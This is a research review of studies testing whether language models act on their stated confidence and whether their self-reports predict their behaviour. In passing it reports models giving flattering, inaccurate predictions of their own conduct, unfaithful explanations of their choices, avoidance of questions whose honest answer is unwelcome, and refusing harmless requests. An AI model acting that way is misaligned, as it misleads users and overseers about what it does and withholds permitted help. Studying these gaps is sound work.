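Researchers can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the earlier ones. They can also ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so the model can't remember the probability and adjust its decision to match. This is an advantage over studying people, since someone who has just predicted her opponent's move may remember her prediction and choose her own move to fit it. The disadvantage is that researchers can't pay a model to be accurate, so they have to tell it what a right or wrong decision is worth and see whether it acts accordingly.

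### What verbal confidence reflects

The usual way to find out how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. Its verbal confidence is the probability it gives, in words or numbers, that the answer is right. A typical prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase from a list, such as "almost certain". The model generates this rating as it generates any other text, so the rating might have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

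Token probabilities are a second measure of a model's confidence, which users rarely see. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95%, it strongly favours that answer. The confidence a model states in words could simply be a report of these probabilities.

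A model's stated confidence seems to reflect more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while its internal activity just after the answer explained 38%.

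They also looked for the moment when the estimate forms. They copied the model's activity from just after a low-confidence answer, before the request for a confidence rating, to the same place after a high-confidence answer. The model then stated lower confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer hadn't changed. When the researchers stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer while it stated its confidence, the rating hardly changed. So the model seems to assess an answer automatically as it produces it, and to draw on that assessment later if asked. The researchers found similar signs in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers.

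*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) then examined what the assessment measures. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence. In a second step, it saw its answer again and either showed it to an imaginary user or withheld it and replied "I don't know". Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 answered without reasoning first, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and a second version of Qwen 3 reasoned before answering.

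In Kumaran's tests, verbal confidence predicted whether a model would later show or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher rating between 51% and 77% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the format of the rating. A figure of 50% would mean that the ratings were unrelated to correctness. When the pair was one answer that the model later showed and one that it later withheld, the shown answer had the higher rating more often than the right answer had, by 16 percentage points on average.

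Some of this gap is automatic. If a model withholds every answer below 70% confidence, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict the truth. To test for anything more, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still partly predicted which answers they would withhold, typically ranking 64% of pairs correctly, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

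The activity inside Gemma 4 supported the same conclusion. A simple statistical classifier used the activity just after each answer, before any mention of withholding, to predict whether the model would later withhold that answer. Given one answer that the model withheld and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 94% of the time, compared with only 66% for pairs of right and wrong answers. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for low verbal confidence made the model withhold more answers, so the link isn't only a correlation.

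Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mostly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, which is close to Ramsey's idea that a degree of belief is a readiness to act. This suggests that a model's stated confidence tends to match its conduct, but that users who read "90%" as the chance that the answer is right may be misled. Kumaran's models weren't given any penalties to weigh, so these tests can't show whether a model withholds answers at the right level of confidence.

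### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, added penalties for wrong answers. In their framework, RiskEval, a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for replying "ABSTAIN". The researchers told the model these scores in the prompt and asked it for an answer with a numerical confidence. They varied λ up to 100.

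Like a person in this position, the model should answer only when its stated confidence is above the decision threshold, λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold is about 91% when the penalty is 10 and 99% when it is 100. If the model is 67% confident and the penalty is 10, its expected score for answering is 0.67 − 0.33 × 10, or −2.63 points, so it should abstain.

Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model follows this rule, given its stated confidence. Regret is the expected number of points lost by departing from the rule, calculated from the same stated confidence. Answering in the example has a regret of 2.63. Because regret grows with the penalty, Wang and colleagues divide it by 1 + λ, which gives 2.63/11, or 0.24. This equals the gap between the model's confidence of 67% and the threshold of 91%. Neither measure depends on whether the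 answer was right.

The researchers tested ten models on three sets of questions. The hardest set was Humanity's Last Exam, from which they used 128 expert-level questions at each penalty for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, but that is appropriate, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

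The table gives averages for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so a model that always abstained would score 0. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

| Model | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Regret | Score | Score under the rule |
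|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 37% | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
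| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

These are poor results, but policy consistency alone can be misleading. GPT-4.1-mini acted against its stated confidence 85% of the time, but its regret implies that it missed the threshold by only about 7 percentage points each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted against its confidence much less often, but missed by about 31 points each time. A model can also look consistent because it is overconfident. Qwen3-Next came second on policy consistency and had the lowest regret, largely because its stated confidence averaged 94%, and a model that confident usually has little reason to abstain. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 82 points.

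In a second version of the prompt, Wang and colleagues told each model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it wasn't confident enough. Abstention and regret both stayed about the same. The researchers take this to mean that models have a deep-seated habit of answering, which a simple instruction can't override. They may be right, but both prompts also included the instruction to "provide your best answer", which could have encouraged the model to answer, and neither gave the threshold.

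The simple rule in the last column did much better. It used only the penalty and the confidence the model had already stated, yet it improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to almost zero.

However, all ten scores under the rule are negative, so a model that abstained every time would have scored higher. The rule can only be as good as the confidence it uses, and these models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had an average gap of 50 points between confidence and accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' stated confidence was more accurate and the rule was more useful. It raised GPT-5-mini's score at high penalties from −0.181 to 0.007, which is slightly better than abstaining every time.

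Acting on a stated confidence that is too low can also be a mistake. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% but got about 97% of its answers right. At penalties of 10 or more, it acted against its stated confidence on 98% of the problems by answering them. It scored 0.005, and following the rule would have reduced its score to 0.002. The difference is tiny, but it shows that inconsistency sometimes does no harm, as when a father who says a vaccine is poison takes his daughter to the clinic anyway.

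Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have an internal probability that fits its decisions better than the number it states. If so, the models in RiskEval were misreporting their confidence rather than failing to act on it. The scores can't show which failure occurred, just as a householder's not buying a flood barrier can't show whether she believes the risk she stated.

### What decisions add to stated probabilities

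Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had already reported a mismatch between the confidence that models give on fixed sets of questions and their behaviour in interactive settings. One of their tests was whether models bet on events in the same direction as their beliefs. A model that puts the chance of rain at 80% and then bets against rain at even odds would fail. Such a test catches plain contradictions, but it can't show whether a model distinguishes between 55% and 95%, because the model should bet on rain at even odds in both cases.

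In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a more sensitive test. In four medical settings, they asked models from several families for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. RiskEval gives the model a penalty for mistakes and relies on the model accepting it. Yamin and colleagues' test allows a model to weigh a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary treatment in any way, as long as its preferences depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill.

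Even so, a stated probability must meet two conditions to be the belief behind a model's decisions. First, it must reflect everything the model has picked up about the patient that affects its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and recommends treatment for 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 turn out to have the disease, but only 10 of the other 50 do, the model's recommendations contain information about who is ill that its stated probabilities leave out.

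A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would meet the first condition, because neither would contain any information. So the second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, decisions must shift towards options that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions apply to a broad class of decision-makers, including ones who make random errors or dislike departing from a default.

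The tested models didn't fully meet the first condition. Their decisions contained some information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Noise could account for part of it. If a model's stated probability for the same patient varies between conversations, its decision provides a second measure of the same belief and will usually improve the prediction a little. Wolff and Folli's players, who often couldn't repeat their own probabilities seven seconds later, would have had the same problem.

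The test also can't detect a model that distorts its probabilities in a regular way. For example, a model might always state half the probability it acts on. It would still meet both conditions, because an observer could explain its decisions equally well by saying that it believes the lower figure and acts at a lower threshold. The test can't rule out this explanation because it makes no assumptions about how the model weighs possible outcomes. RiskEval can catch such a model, but only by assuming that the model tries to maximize its points.

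### One belief behind sixteen answers

Some researchers doubt that models are coherent enough to have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists the evidence for this doubt, including the mismatch that Pal and colleagues reported. It also cites *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chacha Chen and colleagues, 2026) as arguing that models' stated probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

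*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, across separate conversations, models frequently gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, rated a broad claim as less likely than a narrower one, or changed their probabilities when the same event was described differently. Stronger models mostly avoided these errors within a single conversation. But models that didn't reason before answering failed to revise their probabilities correctly as new evidence came in. If a model gives a patient a 60% chance of being ill in one conversation and a 60% chance of being healthy in another, no decision about her treatment can properly reflect both estimates.

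Smolin and Wilder reply that people are incoherent in all these ways too, and that we can still predict what people will do from what they believe. They therefore ask whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a model will respond to many different questions about the same case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript up to some point in a game of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and has to judge which of two groups of participants had the higher average result.

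The researchers asked 16 questions about each case, in separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, one as a number, one as a range and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote out the player. One of these gave no further guidance. The other 12 gave the model a decision threshold of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, each expressed in three ways.

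In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, the language model has a hidden belief, z, about each case, and the probability it states varies randomly around z. Each yes-or-no question has its own threshold, t, and its own β, which measures how sharply the language model switches from no to yes as z passes t. The odds of a yes are the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of t, raised to the power β. If z is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and t is 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the ratio is 2.25. The language model then answers yes 69% of the time if β is 1, and 96% of the time if β is 4, which is close to a fixed rule of answering yes whenever z is above t.

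The researchers estimated the thresholds and the values of β from some of the cases. For each case they had held back, they then inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. The nine models were DeepSeek V3.2, three sizes of Gemma 3, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

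They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction gives a patient whom the model would screen a higher chance of screening than one whom it wouldn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. Giving each case a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions, so one number seemed to be enough.

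To check that their statistical model wasn't so flexible that it would find a pattern in anything, Smolin and Wilder also fitted it on two domains and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two ways of expressing the threshold and tested it on the remaining one. For the most capable language models, its predictions stayed accurate even when both the domain and the wording were new.

For the best models, a single stated probability is usually enough to find out what the model believes, without asking 15 other questions. It carried over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. The weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their beliefs, and those beliefs were only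 loosely related to what the models did.

Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all their figures and still deny that models really have beliefs. They measured revealed belief and found that in the best models it is close to stated belief. Each decision was a single choice about a written case, so it is still unclear whether a model's stated probabilities would predict what it does over a long task.

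### The same odds in different words

Smolin and Wilder use the 12 decisions with a threshold to look for framing effects, which are changes in a decision when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. One version of a kidney question says to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Another says that missing a case is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Anyone maximising expected points or minimising expected harm should screen the patient or take the bet whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

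Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept the bet than to make the same decision in another form. A model with an inferred belief of 15% might follow the 10% rule and screen the patient but decline the bet, even though the bet is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1, or half a point, on average. Smolin and Wilder point out that a dislike of risk could make this rational. That might justify a person's refusal, but it is hard to see what a model would lose by risking one imaginary point.

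Smolin and Wilder plot thresholds for three models, which are, from least to most capable, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds came closest to those in its instructions, and framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Even in the weaker models, decisions under each framing varied with the same hidden belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief in a useful sense, but don't reliably turn them into numbers or apply a stated rule to those numbers.

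A model's belief can also change while it reasons. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a given case. When a researcher asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, as Yamin and colleagues did, some of the mismatch may therefore arise because the model reached a different belief the second time, which is more like changing its mind than failing to act on a belief.

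### Why the studies disagree

Models look almost incapable of acting on their stated confidence in RiskEval, while the best of Smolin and Wilder's models do so quite reliably. This is probably partly because the studies tested different models. All ten in RiskEval date from 2025, and many are small, cheap versions such as GPT-5-nano. Smolin and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, which are newer, and found that coherence rose with capability.

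But the design of the tests probably also matters. Gemini 3 Flash was tested in RiskEval, where models answered nearly every question. It was also among the four reasoning models in Kumaran's tests, which withheld between 4% and 46% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions. Kumaran's models decided whether to withhold an answer after they had given it, and the prompt presented withholding as one of two ordinary options. In RiskEval, a model had to decline the task it had just received. Wang and colleagues suspect that training and public leaderboards have taught models to answer regardless of risk. Smolin and Wilder's decision tasks are unlikely to trigger such a habit, because declining a bet or not screening a patient still answers the question.

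The thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's study are also lower, running from 5% to 33.3%, while RiskEval's results are worst at thresholds above 91%. Small errors in stated confidence matter more near the top of the scale. With a penalty of 100, for example, a model that is 95% sure should abstain, but overstating its confidence by five points would make answering look right.

The measures also differ in that concordance depends only on whether a model's decisions follow the order of its stated probabilities, while policy consistency depends on whether each decision is on the right side of the threshold. Suppose a model gives four patients a 5%, 15%, 30% and 70% chance of disease, and is told to screen anyone above 10%. If it screens only the last patient, its concordance is perfect, but half of its decisions are wrong. Smolin and Wilder's headline figures would not reveal this fault, but their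 separate threshold estimates would.

Ranking can't explain all of the disagreement, however. The models in RiskEval abstained so rarely that there was little to rank, and GPT-5.6 Terra did fairly well on exact thresholds. A reluctance to abstain seems the best explanation of RiskEval's results, since it would account for models that state low confidence and answer anyway. But none of the studies described here varied the age of the model and the type of decision separately on the same questions, so newer models may have overcome the problem.

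One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give older and newer models the same hard questions and ask each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. They would then offer the same payoffs in three forms: a choice between giving the answer and abstaining, a bet on whether the answer is right, and an instruction to give the answer only above a stated confidence threshold. The thresholds should span 5% to 99%.

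If GPT-5-mini accepted and declined the bets correctly but still wouldn't abstain, the cause would be its habit of answering. If it succeeded only when the prompt stated the threshold, it would be having trouble working out the threshold from the payoffs. If it failed in all three forms while GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded, the improvement between models would explain most of the disagreement. The researchers should also ask for each confidence rating several times, because a model whose rating varies between 85% and 95% can't be expected to make the same decision every time when the threshold is 91%.

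## Do language models behave as they say they do?

A self-report is an agent's description of its own traits, values or likely conduct. A language model gives one when it says that it values honesty or wouldn't give in to pressure. This is a claim about how it will behave in thousands of future conversations, unlike a statement that it is 85% sure of a particular answer. Accurate self-reports would be very useful, because developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet.

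Researchers check self-reports much as they check stated confidence. In one conversation they ask a model which principle it favours, what it is like or how often it would do something. In other conversations they put it in situations where it has to choose, and they compare its choices with its self-report. The hard part is deciding which choice a general self-report implies in a particular situation.

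### Principles and cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, and paired each with several concrete scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the paired scenarios, the model controlled a self-driving car about to hit five pedestrians. It chose to swerve when swerving would hit one other person, but not when swerving would hit two.

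Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the model's principle, since someone who cared only about the number of lives would swerve both times. But GPT-4.1 had agreed only to sacrifice one life for five, and a person could accept that and still refuse to sacrifice two. The clearer conflict is between the model's first choice and its explanation for the second, which was that swerving would harm two people who were not otherwise at risk. That was equally true of the one person it had chosen to hit.

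To measure the gap, the researchers asked each general question in ten wordings and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 50% of the time would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this could be chance, since a model that chose between two principles at random with equal odds, giving ten answers in each setting, would still have an average deviation of about 0.18.

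The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of these figures because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though they had told it to choose. They suspect its training taught it to avoid committing itself. That may be right, but "it depends" is also a sensible answer to many questions about sacrificing lives or sharing out money.

### When a model may answer "it depends"

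Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the measured gap depends on whether a model may give that answer. They studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. First they asked each model which of two values mattered more, and ranked the values by how often the model chose them. Then they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which the options favoured different values, and ranked the values again by its choices. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

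When the models always had to choose, the correlations varied widely. The researchers then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. This raised the correlations markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. If a model that is nearly indifferent between privacy and creativity has to choose one, its answer counts as much as a firm preference.

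So part of the gap in the first comparison came from the method. But when the models could also give neutral answers, the correlations for many of them fell to zero or below. This doesn't mean that they had stopped acting on their values, because some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, leaving few choices from which to rank their values. If a model were neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices would remain for ranking 16 values.

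Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should take neutral answers into account rather than discard them. A model that answers "it depends" and then favours privacy in one case and safety in another has acted consistently with its answer. Researchers could learn more by asking the model what its choice depends on, changing that detail, and seeing whether the choice changes.

They also tried reminding each model of its own stated ranking while it worked through the dilemmas. The reminders rarely made a model's choices fit its ranking better, and they made the Claude models less consistent. Earlier work had found that such reminders helped more with three values than with six, so a list of 16 may be too long to apply.

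### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that Gu's scenarios were hypothetical, so the models faced no consequences from their choices. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were usually more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

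In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. In a third experiment, the models chose between tasks from different occupations. The researchers cut off the models' work on these tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

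This design comes from economics, where researchers often make people live with their choices so that they have a reason to choose what they really want. This reasoning applies less clearly to a model, because nobody knows whether sorting 160 words burdens it. Still, the choices resemble ordinary conduct more than an opinion about an imaginary car does.

However, these experiments can't show how large the gap is, because they didn't compare the models' choices with what the models said they would choose. A good test would be to ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether it would avoid a question because the honest answer might upset someone. If it said no but kept choosing the more comfortable question, its behavior would contradict what it said.

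### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often measure people's traits by asking how far they agree with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion". *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) adapted 155 such statements to describe the advice a model tends to give. It then turned each into realistic requests for advice with two possible answers, one that fitted the statement and one that went against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked his savings or his work schedule. All the human raters preferred that he wait and check, but Grok 4 told him to book it.

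All 25 models in the study rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness. But on dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The researchers left out dilemmas like the Iceland trip, where people largely agreed, because a model might depart from its usual tendency when one answer is clearly better.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because a score below the middle of a scale doesn't imply a rate below 50%. There were good reasons to act quickly in these dilemmas, so a cautious adviser might recommend it in 55% of such cases and almost never in ordinary life. A more troubling result is that a model's self-rating often failed to predict how it would compare with other models. If self-ratings were informative, the models that called themselves more impulsive should have given more impulsive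 advice.

The statements could also be to blame, since psychologists wrote the originals for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users. He gave every item to each of 25 models 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A guarded model is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests.

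He then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves had little to do with these ratings:

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and human ratings | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
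| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |

Suppose someone wants the more guarded of two models and picks the one that describes itself as more guarded. With a correlation of −0.14, and scores that follow a bell curve, she would be right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded.

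The range for guardedness includes zero, so models that describe themselves as more guarded aren't necessarily less guarded in practice, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely. The human ratings were reliable enough to show such a relationship, because Contreras estimates that a perfect self-report of guardedness could have reached a correlation of about 0.78 with them. The human ratings also agreed fairly well with those of three language models acting as judges.

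Verbosity is a partial exception. With a correlation of 0.40, the same person would pick the more verbose model about 63% of the time, though with only 25 models this result is uncertain too. Models that called themselves verbose didn't clearly write more words, so they may have been describing a habit of adding things nobody asked for, such as disclaimers and offers of further help.

### Predicting one's own conduct

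A model that describes its character inaccurately might still be able to predict what it would do in a particular situation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined this in 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, using nine existing tests of behaviour. The tests covered problems such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. One measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model dropped a correct exam answer when the user disagreed. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rate in every subject, then calculated the correlation between its predicted and actual rates.

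Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. A prediction like that can't show where the model is most likely to fail, so the researchers scored it as zero. They also asked models how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the model in question. The average correlations across all nine tests were:

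| What the models saw | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but a model's answers about itself still predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The last column averages the answers of several other models, which cancels out some of their errors, so its higher correlations don't show that other models knew a model better than it knew itself. For instance, if ten models' answers each correlated 0.25 with the behaviour and 0.5 with one another, their average would correlate about 0.34 with the behaviour.

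A fairer comparison is between single answers. A model's answers correlated only slightly more strongly with its own behaviour (0.27) than with the behaviour of other models (0.25), so they contained hardly any information specific to that model.

Self-knowledge can help a model predict its own behaviour only where models differ. In a test of general ability, models found largely the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model. A model that knew nothing about itself could therefore predict its results well by knowing which subjects are difficult. In tests of whether models acting as agents kept to a set policy, the model-specific share was much higher, up to about 97%. Self-knowledge could have helped much more in those tests, yet the models' predictions reached only 0.11 and 0.22. However, the models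 saw only how each task began, so they also had to guess how a long interaction would unfold.

Newer and larger models didn't clearly do better. The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.02 more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

Models gave more favorable answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description, and about 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On the ability test, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher.

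To predict how a model will behave, it is therefore better to ask it about AI agents in general than about itself, because the predictions are equally accurate and less flattering. Measuring similar models is better still. The average behaviour of the other models in the study predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53.

### Simulated people

Some researchers use language models to play human participants because real experiments are expensive. They would like to ask a model how its characters will behave, so that they can spot mistaken assumptions before running a large simulation. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether such predictions match the characters' simulated behavior, using Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

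The researchers used the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. The first player has $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The researchers triple what she sends, and the second player decides how much to give back. If she sends $4, he receives $12, and if he returns half, she ends up with $12. The amount she sends measures how much she trusts him.

Each model first predicted how characteristics such as age, education and openness to new experiences would affect trust. It then played the first player as 50 different characters, and the researchers compared its predictions with the amounts those characters sent. When the models had read the rules before predicting, the typical correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.4 or 0.5. For example, a model might predict that older people are more trusting, but then have its younger characters send more.

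Some of these mismatches came from how the researchers asked about the model's beliefs. When the prompt didn't mention the game and asked Llama 3.1 70B to rank age groups by how trusting they are, its ranking was the exact reverse of the order in its characters' behavior. The ranking matched perfectly when the model instead estimated how many dollars each group would send. The characters' choices were the same in both comparisons, so the model's stated belief must have changed. The order in the characters' behavior could also be partly due to chance, since only 50 characters were split among several age groups.

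Asking for dollar amounts caused a different problem, because the models greatly exaggerated how much some characteristics mattered. All three predicted that openness would explain about 55 percentage points more of the differences between players than it did.

The two Llama models became more consistent when they were shown their own predictions before playing. The smaller one's consistency rose from 0.4 to a perfect 1, but Gemma's fell from 0.4 to about zero. When the researchers slightly changed the predictions and told the models to follow them, all three did so poorly. This matters to anyone who wants to simulate a population that differs from what the model assumes.

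The researchers also asked each model to forecast how much a single character would send over several rounds, against an opponent who returned a fixed sum whenever he could afford it. The forecasts mostly got worse for later rounds.

These results concern how models portray characters as much as their self-knowledge. An actor might say that a miser would never lend money and then improvise a scene as a miser who does. He has portrayed the character inconsistently without misdescribing himself. Mannekote and colleagues give a good reason to distrust such simulations, but much weaker evidence about whether models can describe their own conduct.

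### Why self-reports fail

One explanation is that models learn from their training how people talk about AI assistants, and repeat it when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar favour this view, pointing out that training text contains many descriptions of AI assistants, while nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits. This would explain why a model's answers about itself describe other models almost as well.

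Contreras found similar evidence. Language models acting as judges gave higher responsiveness ratings to models that described themselves as more responsive, with a correlation of 0.53, but people's ratings hardly showed this pattern. Perhaps the models and the model judges share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Contreras is cautious about this result because it rests on a single statistical test that was only just significant.

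But generic talk can't explain everything, because models don't all describe themselves the same way. In his study, each model gave nearly the same answers every time, and the five traits reliably distinguished one model from another. A stable, distinctive self-description can still be wrong, since developers may give their models different ways of talking about themselves without making them behave accordingly.

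Sensitivity to context explains another part of the gap. Blandfort and Pawar had models act in newly written scenarios based on the same descriptions as the tests. Models' behavior in these scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with their behavior in the tests. If a model's behavior changes that much between similar situations, no short description of its character could be very accurate. Self-reports seem just as changeable. When Contreras asked about the same traits through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models ranked in a completely different order.

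Context can't be the full explanation either, since models still predicted their own behaviour poorly after reading the exact questions. This suggests that they also lack self-knowledge. In one comparison, Blandfort and Pawar gave a model and Claude Sonnet 4 the same record of the model's past behaviour. The model predicted its own behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it with a correlation of 0.28, so any self-knowledge the model had beyond the record didn't make up the difference.

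Models can also be wrong about why they did something. In another of Gu's scenarios, GPT-4.1 played Peter and chose a very attractive partner over a richer one. When it played Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the richer one. Asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and stability, although only the character's sex had changed.

Badly designed questionnaires are the easiest explanation to test. Contreras found that the gap remained when every item was about things language models do, so a vocabulary made for people can't be the main cause. He acknowledges that the questionnaire format may still be at fault. A model may respond differently when filling in a questionnaire than when helping someone write an email.

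None of these explanations requires a model to intend to mislead anyone. An intentionally misleading model would have to register in some way how it tends to behave, and say something else so that people would believe it. A model that repeats what people say about AI assistants, or can't predict its own behavior, describes itself poorly but isn't hiding a better description. Even a model that changes its answer between conversations may have no record of its earlier answers.

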